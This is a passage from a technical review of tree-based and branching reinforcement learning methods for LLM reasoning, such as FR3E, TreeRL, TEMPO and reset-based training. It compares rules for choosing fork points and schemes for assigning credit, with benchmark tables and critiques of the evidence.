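Zheng and colleagues trained three models from the Qwen2.5 series, which Alibaba released in 2024: the general 7B and 32B models and Math-7B, which is specialized in mathematics. Current models may respond differently to branching. The easier training problems came from DeepScaleR and the harder ones from SimpleRL, both public collections. Solutions could be up to 16,000 tokens long. Training used no penalty for moving away from the starting model and no entropy bonus.

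The baseline, called GRPO++, is GRPO with dynamic sampling and clip-higher. FR3E also uses both additions, so GRPO++ is a fairer comparison than plain GRPO. The table shows accuracy in percent, first averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and then on the 2024 AIME alone.

| Model | Average, FR3E | Average, GRPO++ | AIME 2024, FR3E | AIME 2024, GRPO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.3 | 58.5 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
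| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 54.3 | 25.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.6 | 62.5 | 40.2 | 34.1 |

FR3E's average score was higher than GRPO++'s with all three models, by 1.8 to 3.1 points. FR3E scored higher in 21 of the 24 individual comparisons, tied in two and lost one by 0.1 points. But the average gives every benchmark the same weight, including AMC23, which has only 40 problems, each answered once by each model. FR3E's 7.5-point lead there with the 7B model amounts to three problems. Without AMC23, the average gains would be 1.3 points for Math-7B, 2.2 for the 7B model and 2.8 for the 32B model.

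The AIME scores average 32 attempts per problem, so they vary less than scores from single attempts. On AIME, the 32B model improved by a large margin, while Math-7B did not improve. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may interfere with what the specialized model learned earlier. Math-7B also reached its length limit early in training, which may have left it less room to improve.

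For the 32B model, the training recipe seems to matter more than branching. *DAPO* started from the same base model, also sampled 16 solutions per problem, and reached 50% on the same competition, almost ten points above FR3E. It used different training problems, a higher length limit and a penalty for overlong solutions. Zheng and colleagues note that their baseline result is consistent with another company's attempt to reproduce DAPO, so the baseline was probably not unusually weak. Still, we can't tell from a six-point gain over a 34% baseline whether FR3E would improve a recipe that already reaches 50%.

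The comparison also does not control for compute. Zheng and colleagues compare the methods at equal numbers of training steps, and they write that inference compute would differ even with equal numbers of rollouts. Continuing from the middle of a solution takes about half as much compute as generating a full one, which favours FR3E. But FR3E also has to generate the base solution and may need extra samples for the filter. They report no token counts, so either method could have used less compute.

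Zheng and colleagues also did not test the parts of FR3E separately. They report no run with forks at random positions and none without the scaling factor, so the gain could come from the choice of forks, from comparing siblings, or from a different amount of sampling. Segment Policy Optimization gives reason for caution, since most of its lead over GRPO may have come from a simple mask on the tokens. Zheng and colleagues report other differences in training, including higher entropy, longer solutions and more prompts on which every continuation was right, but these also describe the method as a whole.

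In an outside test, FR3E and GRPO came out about level. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration*, trained three newer or smaller models on MATH and measured pass@8, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Model | FR3E | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.9 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.6 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.8 | 28.4 |

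On the AIME and AMC sets behind these averages, the two methods never differed by more than one problem. But the test was not a close replication. Zhao and colleagues used plain GRPO's clipping range, limited solutions to 4,096 tokens and sampled only eight per problem, so FR3E had fewer continuations to divide among its forks. They also ran FR3E as a baseline for their own method. In addition, pass@8 can stay level while the accuracy of single answers improves.

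## Are uncertain steps the ones that decide the outcome?

FR3E restarts the policy at the tokens with the highest entropy, on the assumption that a solution is most likely to turn out differently where the policy is least certain. Part of that assumption follows from the definition of value. The value before a token is an average over all the tokens the policy might write next, weighted by their probabilities, so writing a token with probability p can change the value by at most 1 − p. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the limit is 0.01. A single token can therefore change the value by a large amount only if the policy was uncertain about it.

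But an uncertain token may not matter. If a model is equally likely to choose either of two words, and both lead to a right answer equally often, the choice doesn't change the value. A step is decisive only if its alternatives differ in value, as with the earlier steps A and B, which led to right answers 60% and 20% of the time.

Even there, the result of a single continuation depends mostly on later events. The rewards of siblings that start before the choice have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The choice between A and B accounts for only 0.04 of this, and later events account for the other 0.20. If the fork is a harmless choice of words, all of the variance comes from later events, and the siblings' results provide no information about the wording.

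### The candidate rules

Sampling continuations at every position would show which steps are decisive, but it would cost far more than the forks themselves. Trainers therefore use cheaper signals:

| Rule | What it reads | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed spacing or midpoint | Token count | None |
| Line breaks | Formatting | None |
| Token entropy | Spread of the next-token probabilities | Almost none |
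| Surprisal | Probability of the token that the policy sampled | Almost none |
| Sentence entropy | Mean token entropy of a sentence | Splitting the text into sentences |
| Semantic entropy | Token entropy and the difference in meaning between likely tokens | Comparing the 20 likeliest tokens |
| Attention | How strongly later text draws on a step | Reading attention weights |
| Belief shift | Change in the answer the model would give if it had to stop | A short probe at each candidate position |
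| Outside judge | Another model's rating of each step's importance | At least one call per step |

The surprisal of a sampled token is −ln p, where p is the token's probability, and entropy is the probability-weighted average of surprisal over all possible tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is 0.06 nats, while the surprisal is 0.01 nats when the common token is sampled and 4.6 nats when the rare one is.

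Zhao and colleagues proposed semantic entropy because high token entropy can reflect a choice between words with much the same function. In their example, the most uncertain position offered "can" or "need", and the reasoning after either word was identical. Their measure multiplies token entropy by how different the likely tokens are, judged by the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens). The difference can be measured as one minus the average similarity of two tokens drawn from the distribution. An even choice between unrelated words then scores 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35, while an even choice between near-synonyms with a similarity of 0.8 scores only 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.07. The printed formula leaves out the "one minus", which would make these scores negative and rank near-certain tokens highest, so Zhao and colleagues presumably used something closer to this version in their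 experiments.

### Evidence for entropy

Much of the interest in uncertain tokens comes from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), in which Wang, Yu and colleagues concluded that a minority of high-entropy "forking tokens" accounts for most of the learning in RLVR. Their method updates the policy only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Yeo and colleagues later ran it as a baseline on four models. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it scored 29.7% with Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 26.8% for GRPO on all tokens. With the other three models, the two methods were within half a point of each other, so leaving out 80% of the tokens never lowered the average score by more than half a point.

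This is weaker support for forking at high-entropy tokens than it seems. Near-certain tokens barely affect the update because training has little room to make them more likely. The expected squared size of the update to the network's next-token scores is 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each possible token. This is 0.5 for an even choice and 0.02 for a 99-to-1 choice. High-entropy tokens would therefore dominate learning even if most of them were choices of wording.

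Yeo and colleagues tested forks more directly by resampling. For each of two models, they took 20 problems that the model solved in 6 to 14 of 32 attempts, and picked two right and two wrong solutions to each. In every solution they found two stretches of 32 tokens, one with high average entropy and one with low, at similar positions and outside the first and last 20% of the text. They then sampled 64 continuations from just before each stretch. The table shows how many reached the right answer.

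| Model | Original solution | Restart before a confident stretch | Restart before an uncertain stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Right | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Wrong | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Right | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Wrong | 3.2% | 15.9% |

Restarting from an uncertain stretch, rather than a confident one, made the model less likely to repeat a correct solution and more likely to correct a wrong one. Two continuations from an uncertain stretch shared only their first 4 to 7 tokens on average, compared with 28 to 30 of the first 32 for two from a confident stretch.

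For a trainer looking for mixed results, continuing from uncertain stretches helps mainly when the original solution was wrong. If every prefix had the average value in the table for the smaller model, four continuations of a wrong solution would include both right and wrong answers 51% of the time from an uncertain stretch and 25% of the time from a confident one. For right solutions, the figures would be 84% and 86%.

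The size of this gain is uncertain because the test used only 40 failed solutions per model. In a follow-up on newly drawn failures, restarts before confident stretches succeeded 15.9% of the time with the smaller model, up from 7.0% in the original test and close to the original rate for uncertain stretches. With the larger model, the rate rose from 3.2% to 10.5%. Yeo and colleagues did not repeat the measurement at uncertain stretches, so the true gap could be much smaller than the one in the table.

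The follow-up also showed that changing a confident passage can improve the outcome. Inserting a short cue to reconsider the step raised the success rate from 15.9% to 25.8% with the smaller model and from 10.5% to 17.4% with the larger one. A different passage would often have helped, but the policy almost never wrote one without the cue. Ordinary forking cannot reveal this, because the sibling continuations mostly repeat the same passage.

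### Evidence against entropy

If entropy peaks marked decisive steps, forking there should clearly beat forking at random. In Zhao and colleagues' training runs, it barely did. They measured pass@8, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Random forks | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.9 | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.1 | 48.9 | 51.2 |
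| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.0 | 49.3 | 55.8 |

Choosing forks by token entropy beat choosing them at random by less than a point with every model, while choosing them by semantic entropy beat random choice by 1.7 to 6.7 points. Zhao and colleagues report each run's best score on each benchmark, and three of the four benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

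Another weakness is that entropy peaks cluster. Yu and colleagues measured this in their work on DATPO, a training method that samples solutions as a tree. They found that 23.6% of pairs of token-entropy forks were at most 5% of the solution's length apart, compared with 12.9% for sentence entropy and 8.9% for random forks.

Yu and colleagues compared the rules by having Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write one solution to each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME. Each rule then placed four forks in each of these same solutions, and the model wrote four continuations from each fork. The first column of figures shows how often at least one of the resulting 17 solutions per problem was right, averaged over five repeats. The second shows single-answer accuracy on 500 MATH problems after separate training runs with a 3B model.

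| Fork rule | At least one of 17 right (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0 | 61.5 |
| Token entropy | 12.0 | 61.3 |
| Fixed spacing | 13.3 | 61.1 |
| Token entropy, forks at least 5% apart | 14.0 | |
| Attention | 14.7 | 62.1 |
| Token entropy, forks at least 10% apart | 15.3 | |
| Sentence entropy | 17.3 | 63.5 |

Forks chosen by token entropy scored lower than evenly spaced forks and 5.3 points lower than forks chosen by sentence entropy. Forcing the token-entropy forks apart recovered 3.3 of those points. But spreading the forks is not enough by itself. Random forks were less clustered than either kind of entropy fork but scored lowest, and evenly spaced forks scored 4 points lower than sentence-entropy forks. Yu and colleagues attribute the rest of sentence entropy's lead to its being a better signal for meaningful decisions.

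That explanation is plausible, but the test is small. The gap between token and sentence entropy is only 1.6 problems out of 30. The position of the forks may also have affected the results. A weak model makes many early mistakes on competition problems, and only a fork placed before a mistake can avoid it. Fixed spacing always places one fork a fifth of the way through, and the attention rule picks the earliest steps among the 20% that receive the most attention from later text. In training, token entropy and random forks again performed about the same.

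### Probing for the model's expected answer

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study by researchers at Salesforce and the University of Minnesota, measures changes in the model's expected answer instead of uncertainty about the next word. Its main method probes the policy after it has finished a solution. The trainer truncates the text at each of up to 16 evenly spaced line breaks, appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is", and records the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens. These probabilities show how the model would begin its answer if it had to stop there.

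The trainer compares the probabilities at neighbouring line breaks, p and q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they have no token in common. For example, if a step lowers the probability that the forced answer begins with "5" from 70% to 20% and raises the probability that it begins with "7" from 30% to 80%, the score is 0.13. The trainer forks just before the step with the highest score, so the siblings write that step again. The probe only determines where to fork. The verifier still determines the rewards, so a misleading score wastes samples but does not cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

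The study proves that the probability of the right answer's first token cannot change by more than √(2 × JS) across a step, so a score of 0.005 rules out a change of more than 0.1. But this bound applies to an answer the model gives immediately, whereas the value of a prefix depends on the answer the policy reaches after further reasoning. In the VinePPO example with complex numbers, the value reached 1.0 as soon as the policy had multiplied out the brackets. A forced answer might become right only later, when the policy worked out the ratio, and a fork there would be too late because the value had already risen. A change from one wrong answer to another can also score highly without affecting the value.

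The researchers saw a version of the first problem in models without instruction training. Early in training, these models wrote repetitive or garbled solutions, and the largest shift often came in the last few tokens, where an answer happened to appear. The trainer therefore probed only the first half of each solution from these models.

The study also tests two readings of the network's internal activity. The first, the layer reading, tracks changes in how strongly each layer already favours the solution's final answer. The second uses a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to a change of belief, learned from examples of growing confidence and doubt. This direction goes out of date as the policy changes, so the researchers used it only for tests on fixed models.

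Probing adds little compute because the software can reuse its stored results for the text before each cut. The researchers estimate that it increases the compute of a training step by at most 0.45% to 1.3% in mathematics and 0.67% to 4.3% in code, depending on the model.

### A check against sampled values

Before any training, the researchers tested whether the rules could find real changes in value. Four models each wrote one solution to every problem in the 2025 and 2026 AIME (60 problems) and GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test (198 questions). The researchers estimated the value at up to 128 line breaks per solution by sampling 16 continuations from each break. They used each rule to pick ten of those points and joined their values with straight lines. The error is the total distance between these lines and the full value curve, so it is low when the chosen points include the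 curve's turns. The researchers excluded solutions with flat curves.

| Rule | Error, AIME | Error, GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.168 | 6.133 |
| Even spacing | 4.156 | 6.124 |
| Entropy | 4.100 | 6.041 |
| Line breaks | 4.089 | 6.056 |
| Outside judge (GPT-5.5) | 4.069 | 6.042 |
| Answer probe | 4.071 | 5.988 |
| Layer reading | 4.061 | 5.938 |
| Learned direction | 3.999 | 5.935 |
| Best possible choice | 2.874 | 4.499 |

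Some form of belief shift ranked first in all eight combinations of model and test, though the study tested several variants and the best one varied. On AIME, however, entropy closed only 5% of the gap between randomly chosen points and the best possible choice, the answer probe 7%, and the learned direction 13%. Part of that gap can't be closed, because the best possible choice also fits the noise in the curve, and an estimate near 0.5 from 16 continuations has a standard error of 0.125. Even so, no rule came close to locating most of the turning points.

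The study illustrates the difference with one long solution by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model to an AIME geometry problem. The changes in value at each rule's ten forks add up to 1.56 for the probe and 0.44 for entropy. Much of the probe's total could be noise, because near a value of 0.8, two estimates, each from 16 continuations, differ by about 0.11 on average even if the true value hasn't changed. Over ten forks, that would add up to 1.1.

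The positions of the forks are more convincing. All ten of the probe's forks fell in the first 26% of the solution, where continuations still sometimes failed. Six of the ten entropy forks fell in the last quarter, where all 16 continuations from each point were right. The remaining uncertainty there was only about how to phrase the text.

### Training with different forks

The researchers then trained three models with four fork rules, keeping the data, rewards and update method the same. For each problem, the policy wrote four solutions, the trainer placed one fork in each, and the policy wrote two continuations from every fork, for a total of 12 solutions. In these runs, the "entropy" rule actually ranked segments by average surprisal. The table shows average accuracy in percent on either three mathematics benchmarks or three difficulty levels of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

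| Model and task | Midpoint | Entropy | Answer probe | Layer reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 19.5 | 20.7 | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| Nemotron-9B, mathematics | 40.9 | 40.0 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 28.6 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B, code | 31.0 | 29.0 | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| Nemotron-9B, code | 64.5 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 31.8 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 31.4 |

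Entropy scored below the midpoint in four of the six comparisons, including both Nemotron runs, although the difference for Qwen on code was only 0.1 points. A belief-shift rule had the best average in five of the six. The exception was Nemotron on code, where cutting each solution at its midpoint did best and the answer probe came second at every difficulty level. The gains were large with OLMo and with Nemotron in mathematics, but at most one point with Qwen3-4B. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the layer reading beat the midpoint by 1.6 points in mathematics and the probe by 1.1 points.

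These are single runs, and each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks. When the researchers compared all rules at a fixed number of steps, a belief-shift rule still led in mathematics with all three models, but entropy led for Qwen on code. For Nemotron and Qwen, belief-shift forks could occur only in the first half of the solution, so some of Nemotron's 4.2-point gain in mathematics may come from forking earlier. OLMo had no such restriction, so its results are better evidence for the probe.

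Other OLMo runs in mathematics suggest that the probe could do better, or that single runs vary a lot. The score was 23.3% when the probe read one token of the forced answer, 22.8% when it read two, and 26.8% when it read four. Reading more tokens should help with answers of several digits, because two different numbers can begin with the same token, but this doesn't explain why two tokens did slightly worse than one. Fork placement mattered less than the update. Keeping the probe but switching to standard GRPO's clipping and loss averaging lowered the score by 8.1 points, about twice the probe's gain over the midpoint.

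### Why the averages and the peaks disagree

Yeo and colleagues found clear differences between uncertain and confident stretches, yet forks at entropy peaks do little better than random or midpoint forks. These results are compatible because the resampling test measured the value before a stretch, not the change across it. In a correct solution, a low value before an uncertain stretch shows that the outcome was still open at that point. The decisive step could be in that stretch or hundreds of tokens later.

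The test also avoided the cases where entropy is most misleading. It excluded the last 20% of each solution, where five of the six wasted entropy forks in the OLMo example fell. It used only problems of medium difficulty, for which the outcome often stays open for a long time. It averaged entropy over 32 tokens, whereas FR3E picks the few highest-entropy tokens in the whole solution. Even if entropy is higher on average where the outcome is open, its highest values can still come mostly from choices of wording.

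Entropy therefore seems to show roughly which part of a solution is undecided, but not reliably which step decides the outcome. Sentence entropy's good results fit this view, since averaging over a sentence dampens single-word peaks. The belief-shift study gives reason for caution, because its entropy rule also averaged over whole segments and still did no better than the midpoint overall. However, that study used surprisal and different models, and neither study compared sentence entropy with the answer probe.

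### When siblings reach the same answer

Choosing good places to branch helps little if the policy reaches the same answer from every branch, because siblings with equal rewards receive no credit. The belief-shift researchers think this explains the small gains with Qwen3-4B. They took a Qwen policy that had trained for 600 steps in an earlier probe run, forked its solutions at many line breaks, and found that 63% of the siblings reached the original solution's answer. The figure was 5% for the untrained Qwen model and zero for OLMo.

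In the trained policy, the probe's scores still tracked how often siblings disagreed with the original answer, which was 55% of the time at the highest-scoring third of line breaks and 24% at the lowest-scoring third. But even in the highest-scoring third, almost half the siblings repeated the answer. The figures are rough because the Qwen sample had 102 siblings on six problems.

Two continuations from the same fork can reach different answers without giving a useful comparison, because two wrong answers both receive a reward of zero. Their rewards differ 50% of the time if the value at the fork (the chance of a correct answer) is 0.5, but only 18% of the time at 0.9 and about 10% at 0.05. As training makes the policy reliable on a problem, forks in its solutions yield fewer useful comparisons, whatever rule is used to place them.

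## How should the results of branches be turned into credit?

After forking, the trainer has a tree of solutions, each marked right or wrong at the end. It must still assign credit to every token, including tokens that several solutions share. Published methods compute this credit differently and can give the same passage quite different weights.

### A worked tree

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a problem, and only solution 1 is right. GRPO gives an advantage of +1.73 to every token of solution 1 and −0.58 to every token of the other three. The trainer then cuts solution 2 partway through and samples two new endings from that point, and both reach the right answer. Solution 2 apparently had a good opening and a bad ending, but GRPO penalised both equally when it used only the first four solutions.

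The tree now has six finished solutions, three of them right. The value at the root (the bare problem) is 3/6 = 0.50, and the value after the opening of solution 2 is 2/3 = 0.67. The credit of each block of text is the change in value across it:

| Block | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of solution 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Old ending, wrong | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
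| Each new ending, right | 0.67 | 1 | +0.33 |

The failed ending now gets the blame, and the opening gets a small positive credit. That credit is unreliable because the value of 0.67 is estimated from three endings and has a standard error of 0.27, so a single tree can't show whether the opening helped. Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, found that with eight continuations per position, early tokens often got credit with the wrong sign. Training on such credit did worse than outcome-only GRPO.

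### Weighting the leaves

The root value in this example has a more basic flaw. It rose from 0.25 to 0.50 because the trainer forked solution 2, which now counts three times while the other solutions count once. Another 20 right endings from the same cut would raise it to 23/26 = 0.88 without the policy getting any better at the problem.

The usual remedy, which *d-TreeRPO* (2025) and the tree version of Segment Policy Optimization both use, is to average at each fork before moving up the tree. The opening of solution 2 then counts once in the root average, as 0.67, so the root value is (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.42. This raises the opening's credit from +0.17 to +0.25. Weighting solutions 1, 3 and 4 by 1/4 each and the three endings of solution 2 by 1/12 each gives the same root value.

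Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) prove in *OPTS-TTPO* that such weights make the expected update from a tree equal to the expected update from unbranched solutions. They checked this with a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter policy, using 32 groups of unbranched solutions as the reference. Without forks, the update had a relative bias of 0.125. With 15 extra endings, counting every token equally raised the bias to 0.488, while the weighted update's bias stayed between 0.122 and 0.126. Equal counting reduced the variance, but with the largest trees its total squared error was still ten times that of the weighted update.

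The proof requires the trainer to choose the forks and weights before seeing what follows them, and many methods break this condition. Suppose every opening has a true value of 0.25, and the trainer samples two new endings for each failed solution. Each fork then has three endings, one of which is certain to be wrong, so their expected average is 2/3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.17, which is too low. The root value is too high, because correct solutions keep their score of 1 while failed ones rise from 0 to an average of 0.17. Its expected value is 0.25 + 0.75 × (2/3 × 0.25) = 0.375.

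A fork rule can cause this problem even if it ignores the outcome. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SIPO* that a passage selected for its high surprisal is not comparable with fresh siblings when surprisal is related to success. In their work on search agents, they correct the selected passage's value for how strongly the rule favoured it. A fixed entropy threshold avoids the problem because entropy depends only on the preceding text. Ranking all positions in a finished solution does not fully avoid it, because later text affects which positions rank highest.

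Lu and colleagues accept some of this bias in their method, which uses a critic to fork where a new ending seems most likely to improve on the old one. In their measurements, choosing the fork this way added a modest bias but found right answers to more problems than forking at a fixed position. On four Qwen3 models, with equal numbers of solutions, the method beat PPO by 0.7 to 2.3 points in single-answer accuracy. It also beat DAPO on three models and tied with it on the fourth. They tested removing the weights only on simulated robots, where it reduced the average gain over PPO from 18.7% to 11.5%, so it is unclear how much the weights matter for accuracy in mathematics.

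Teng and colleagues keep forks out of the baseline. Their trainer makes one cut per problem and samples every ending from the same opening, so the endings form an ordinary GRPO group. The opening's reward is the average result of its endings, which the trainer compares with a running record of the policy's success on that problem. The policy also sees the problem again after the opening, so that it can ignore a bad start. This probably helps the endings, but it makes the opening's credit less informative, because a bad opening lowers the results less when the policy can start over. Teng and colleagues report relative gains of 3.9% and 6.2% over the strongest baselines on two models.

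### Global and local credit in TreeRL

Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, combine a comparison with the whole tree and a comparison at the fork. The policy first writes six solutions. The trainer picks the two tokens with the highest surprisal in each, leaving out those near the end, and samples two new endings from just before each token. That gives 6 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 30 finished solutions for roughly the generation cost of 16 separate ones, since the new endings reuse existing text. (In a sampling test, the tree actually used 12% more tokens.)

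The credit of a step is:

credit = [(V − V_root) + (V − V_parent)] ÷ √n

Here V is the share of right answers among the n finished solutions that contain the step, V_root is the same share for the whole tree, and V_parent is the share at the preceding node. Hou and colleagues call V − V_root the global advantage and V − V_parent the local advantage. In the worked tree, the opening of solution 2 gets (0.17 + 0.17)/√3 = +0.19, the old ending gets −0.50 − 0.67 = −1.17, and each new ending gets +0.50 + 0.33 = +0.83. For an ending, the global advantage is the same as outcome-only credit, and the local advantage adds a comparison with its siblings.

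The division by √n compensates for repeated text. The trainer processes complete solutions, so the opening of solution 2 appears three times in the batch. Without the division, its total weight would be 3 × 0.33 = 1.00. Dividing by 3 would reduce the total to 0.33, as if the opening appeared once, while dividing by √3 reduces it to 0.58. Hou and colleagues introduced the division to prevent overfitting to shared steps, but they don't derive the square root from theory.

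Other methods for training agents weight shared text differently. *ClawGym II* (2026) counts it once per attempt, so heavily branched attempts gain no extra weight. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) weights each segment in proportion to the number of finished attempts that contain it.

Hou and colleagues compared TreeRL with training on 16 unbranched solutions per problem. The scores are percentages averaged over six mathematics and programming benchmarks:

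| Starting model | Before RL | Unbranched | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 24.7 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.0 | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 |

TreeRL scored 1.3 to 2.9 points higher than unbranched training, but finer credit explains only part of this gain. With the 14B model, removing the local advantage lowered the score by 1.3 points, and removing the division by √n lowered it by 1.9. Training on only 16 of the 30 solutions lowered it by 3.2 points, to slightly below unbranched training. The tree's main benefit may therefore be that it supplies nearly twice as many training solutions for a similar amount of generation. This comparison puts the tree at a slight disadvantage, since 16 solutions with shared openings contain less independent information than 16 separate ones. Still, the result supports training on the branches instead of discarding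 them as VinePPO does. However, training on 30 solutions takes more compute than training on 16, and Hou and colleagues found tree sampling about half as fast as ordinary sampling with existing software.

### Sharing credit between solutions

TreeAdv, from Cao and colleagues, gives each token the average GRPO advantage of all the solutions that share it. The six solutions in the worked tree have a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so right solutions have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Three solutions share the opening of solution 2, so it gets (−1 + 1 + 1)/3 = +0.33, while each ending keeps the advantage of its solution. Apart from scale, this is TreeRL's global advantage without the local advantage.

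Under the printed GRPO version of the objective, this averaging changes the update only when clipping takes effect. Plain GRPO on the same six solutions would give the opening −1 once and +1 twice, for a total of +1. TreeAdv gives it +0.33 three times, which also adds up to +1. Most of TreeAdv's benefit therefore probably comes from sampling a tree rather than from the averaging. In the worked example, forking alone turns the opening's negative credit into a positive total.

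Cao and colleagues compared TreeAdv with GRPO or GSPO, a GRPO variant that applies clipping to whole solutions, in twelve pairs of training runs. TreeAdv had the higher average over ten benchmarks in every pair, by 0.3 to 3.1 points, although it often lost on individual benchmarks. Training did not always help. Qwen3-4B in thinking mode scored 57.5% before training, 55.8% after GRPO and 56.7% after TreeAdv.

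TEMPO, which Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, introduced, needs no deliberate forks. It takes an ordinary group of solutions and merges them wherever they begin with the same tokens. The value of a prefix is the average reward of the sampled solutions that begin with it, and the credit of a token is:

credit = [reward − group mean + V(after token) − V(before token)] ÷ standard deviation

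The value changes only where solutions diverge, so at most tokens the credit is the same as in GRPO. In the worked tree, the first token of the old ending gets (−0.50 − 0.67)/0.5 = −2.33, and its other tokens get −1. The first token of each new ending gets +1.67, and its other tokens get +1. Before the division by 0.5, these first-token credits are the same as TreeRL's, but TreeRL applies them to the whole ending.

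A separately sampled solution often diverges from all the others within a few words, and from then on its estimated value equals its own final reward. TEMPO's corrections therefore apply mostly to early tokens, even if the mistake comes a thousand tokens later. In the reported results on MATH, Qwen3-1.7B scored 87.0% with TEMPO and 82.4% with GRPO, and Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% with TEMPO and 87.6% with GRPO. These are large gains for a change that affects few tokens in each solution, and the theory doesn't explain them well, so an independent replication would be valuable.

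Some methods instead branch at fixed intervals. *TreeRPO* (2025) uses fixed-length steps, much like the tree in Segment Policy Optimization. If every branch reaches the same depth, pooling the leaves and averaging at each fork give the same values, so the weighting problem does not arise. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TreeRPO beat GRPO by an average of 2.9 points over four benchmarks. TreePO also generates text in segments. According to Tran and colleagues, it reuses stored computations for shared text, can fall back to earlier points, and estimates an advantage for each segment. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* points out that fixed intervals can split an expression in the middle. *TRACE* (2026) describes Tree-GRPO, which combines a comparison between siblings with one across all complete solutions, much as TreeRL does.

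The trainer has to apply credit to the right tokens, whatever formula it uses. *EPIG-Tree* (Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi, 2026) reports that a coding mistake had restricted updates to a short window after each fork, which left out the answer. Fixing it raised accuracy on a set of hard school problems from 54.7% to 78.1%. On a small set of MATH problems, the paper's tree method scored 38.2% and GRPO scored 20.6%, but the scores for its different rules for placing forks varied by no more than the noise between single runs. An error in the update can thus affect accuracy more than the choice of rule for placing forks.

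### Updating only the new endings

Reset methods avoid having to value shared text by giving it no credit. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) proposed two such methods in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, in which the policy writes its reasoning as a sequence of separate thoughts. The trainer samples solutions until one fails. It collects four other solutions to the problem, then cuts the failed solution between two thoughts and samples four new endings. It computes GRPO advantages separately for each group of four. The trainer masks the shared opening, so the second group trains the policy only on the new endings.

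Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) cuts a solution at a random point. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) shows the policy its failed solution, asks it which thought contains the first mistake, and cuts just before that thought. Like both methods, FR3E compares sibling branches without crediting their shared opening, but it adds a scaling factor and doesn't keep a separate group of full solutions.

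Discarding the failed solution can leave the new endings without credit. In the worked tree, both new endings are right, so without the failed ending there is nothing to compare them with. The stated reason for discarding it is to keep the first group a fair sample, but the sample is still not quite fair, because the trainer keeps the right solutions that came before the failure and drops only the failure. For a problem that the policy solves 25% of the time, this raises the expected success rate in the group of four to 31%.

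Samanta and colleagues also analyse how much choosing the cut well could help. Let p be the share of the policy's states from which a different next step would improve the outcome by at least a set amount. In their model, a perfect guide to these states reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/p² and increases the guaranteed improvement per update by a factor of about 1/p. If p is 0.1, the update needs a hundredth of the samples and has roughly ten times the guaranteed improvement. These are bounds for a single update in an idealised algorithm, and the policy is far from a perfect guide to its own mistakes.

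Self-located cuts did better than random ones in experiments by Samanta and colleagues. They trained two models on 400 olympiad problems, with about eight solutions per problem for each method, and repeated each run with three seeds. SRPO had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and on six of ten with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. RRPO was roughly level with GRPO, so comparing siblings from a shared opening was apparently not enough by itself to improve on outcome-only training.

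It is less certain that SRPO's gains came from better mathematical reasoning. On new olympiad problems like those in training, the Qwen model scored 25.5% with SRPO, 25.0% with GRPO and 26.0% before training. The large gains were on science and common-sense questions. In physics, for example, SRPO scored 45.5% and GRPO 26.9%, though SRPO's scores had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across seeds. The policy may have got better at following instructions or giving answers in the expected form.

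The programming results fit the theory better. On 383 LiveCodeBench problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than either GRPO or RRPO. Training and evaluation used the same problems but different tests of the code. To check where the policy chose to cut, Samanta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 find the first mistake in each failed solution. About half of the cuts came at or before that mistake. At least one of the four new endings was right 28.7% of the time after these cuts, compared with 16.3% when the opening already contained the mistake. All four endings therefore failed 71% of the time even when the opening had no mistake. The policy would have learned nothing from those groups with a right-or-wrong reward, but the trainer gave partial rewards for passing some of the tests.

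### When every attempt fails

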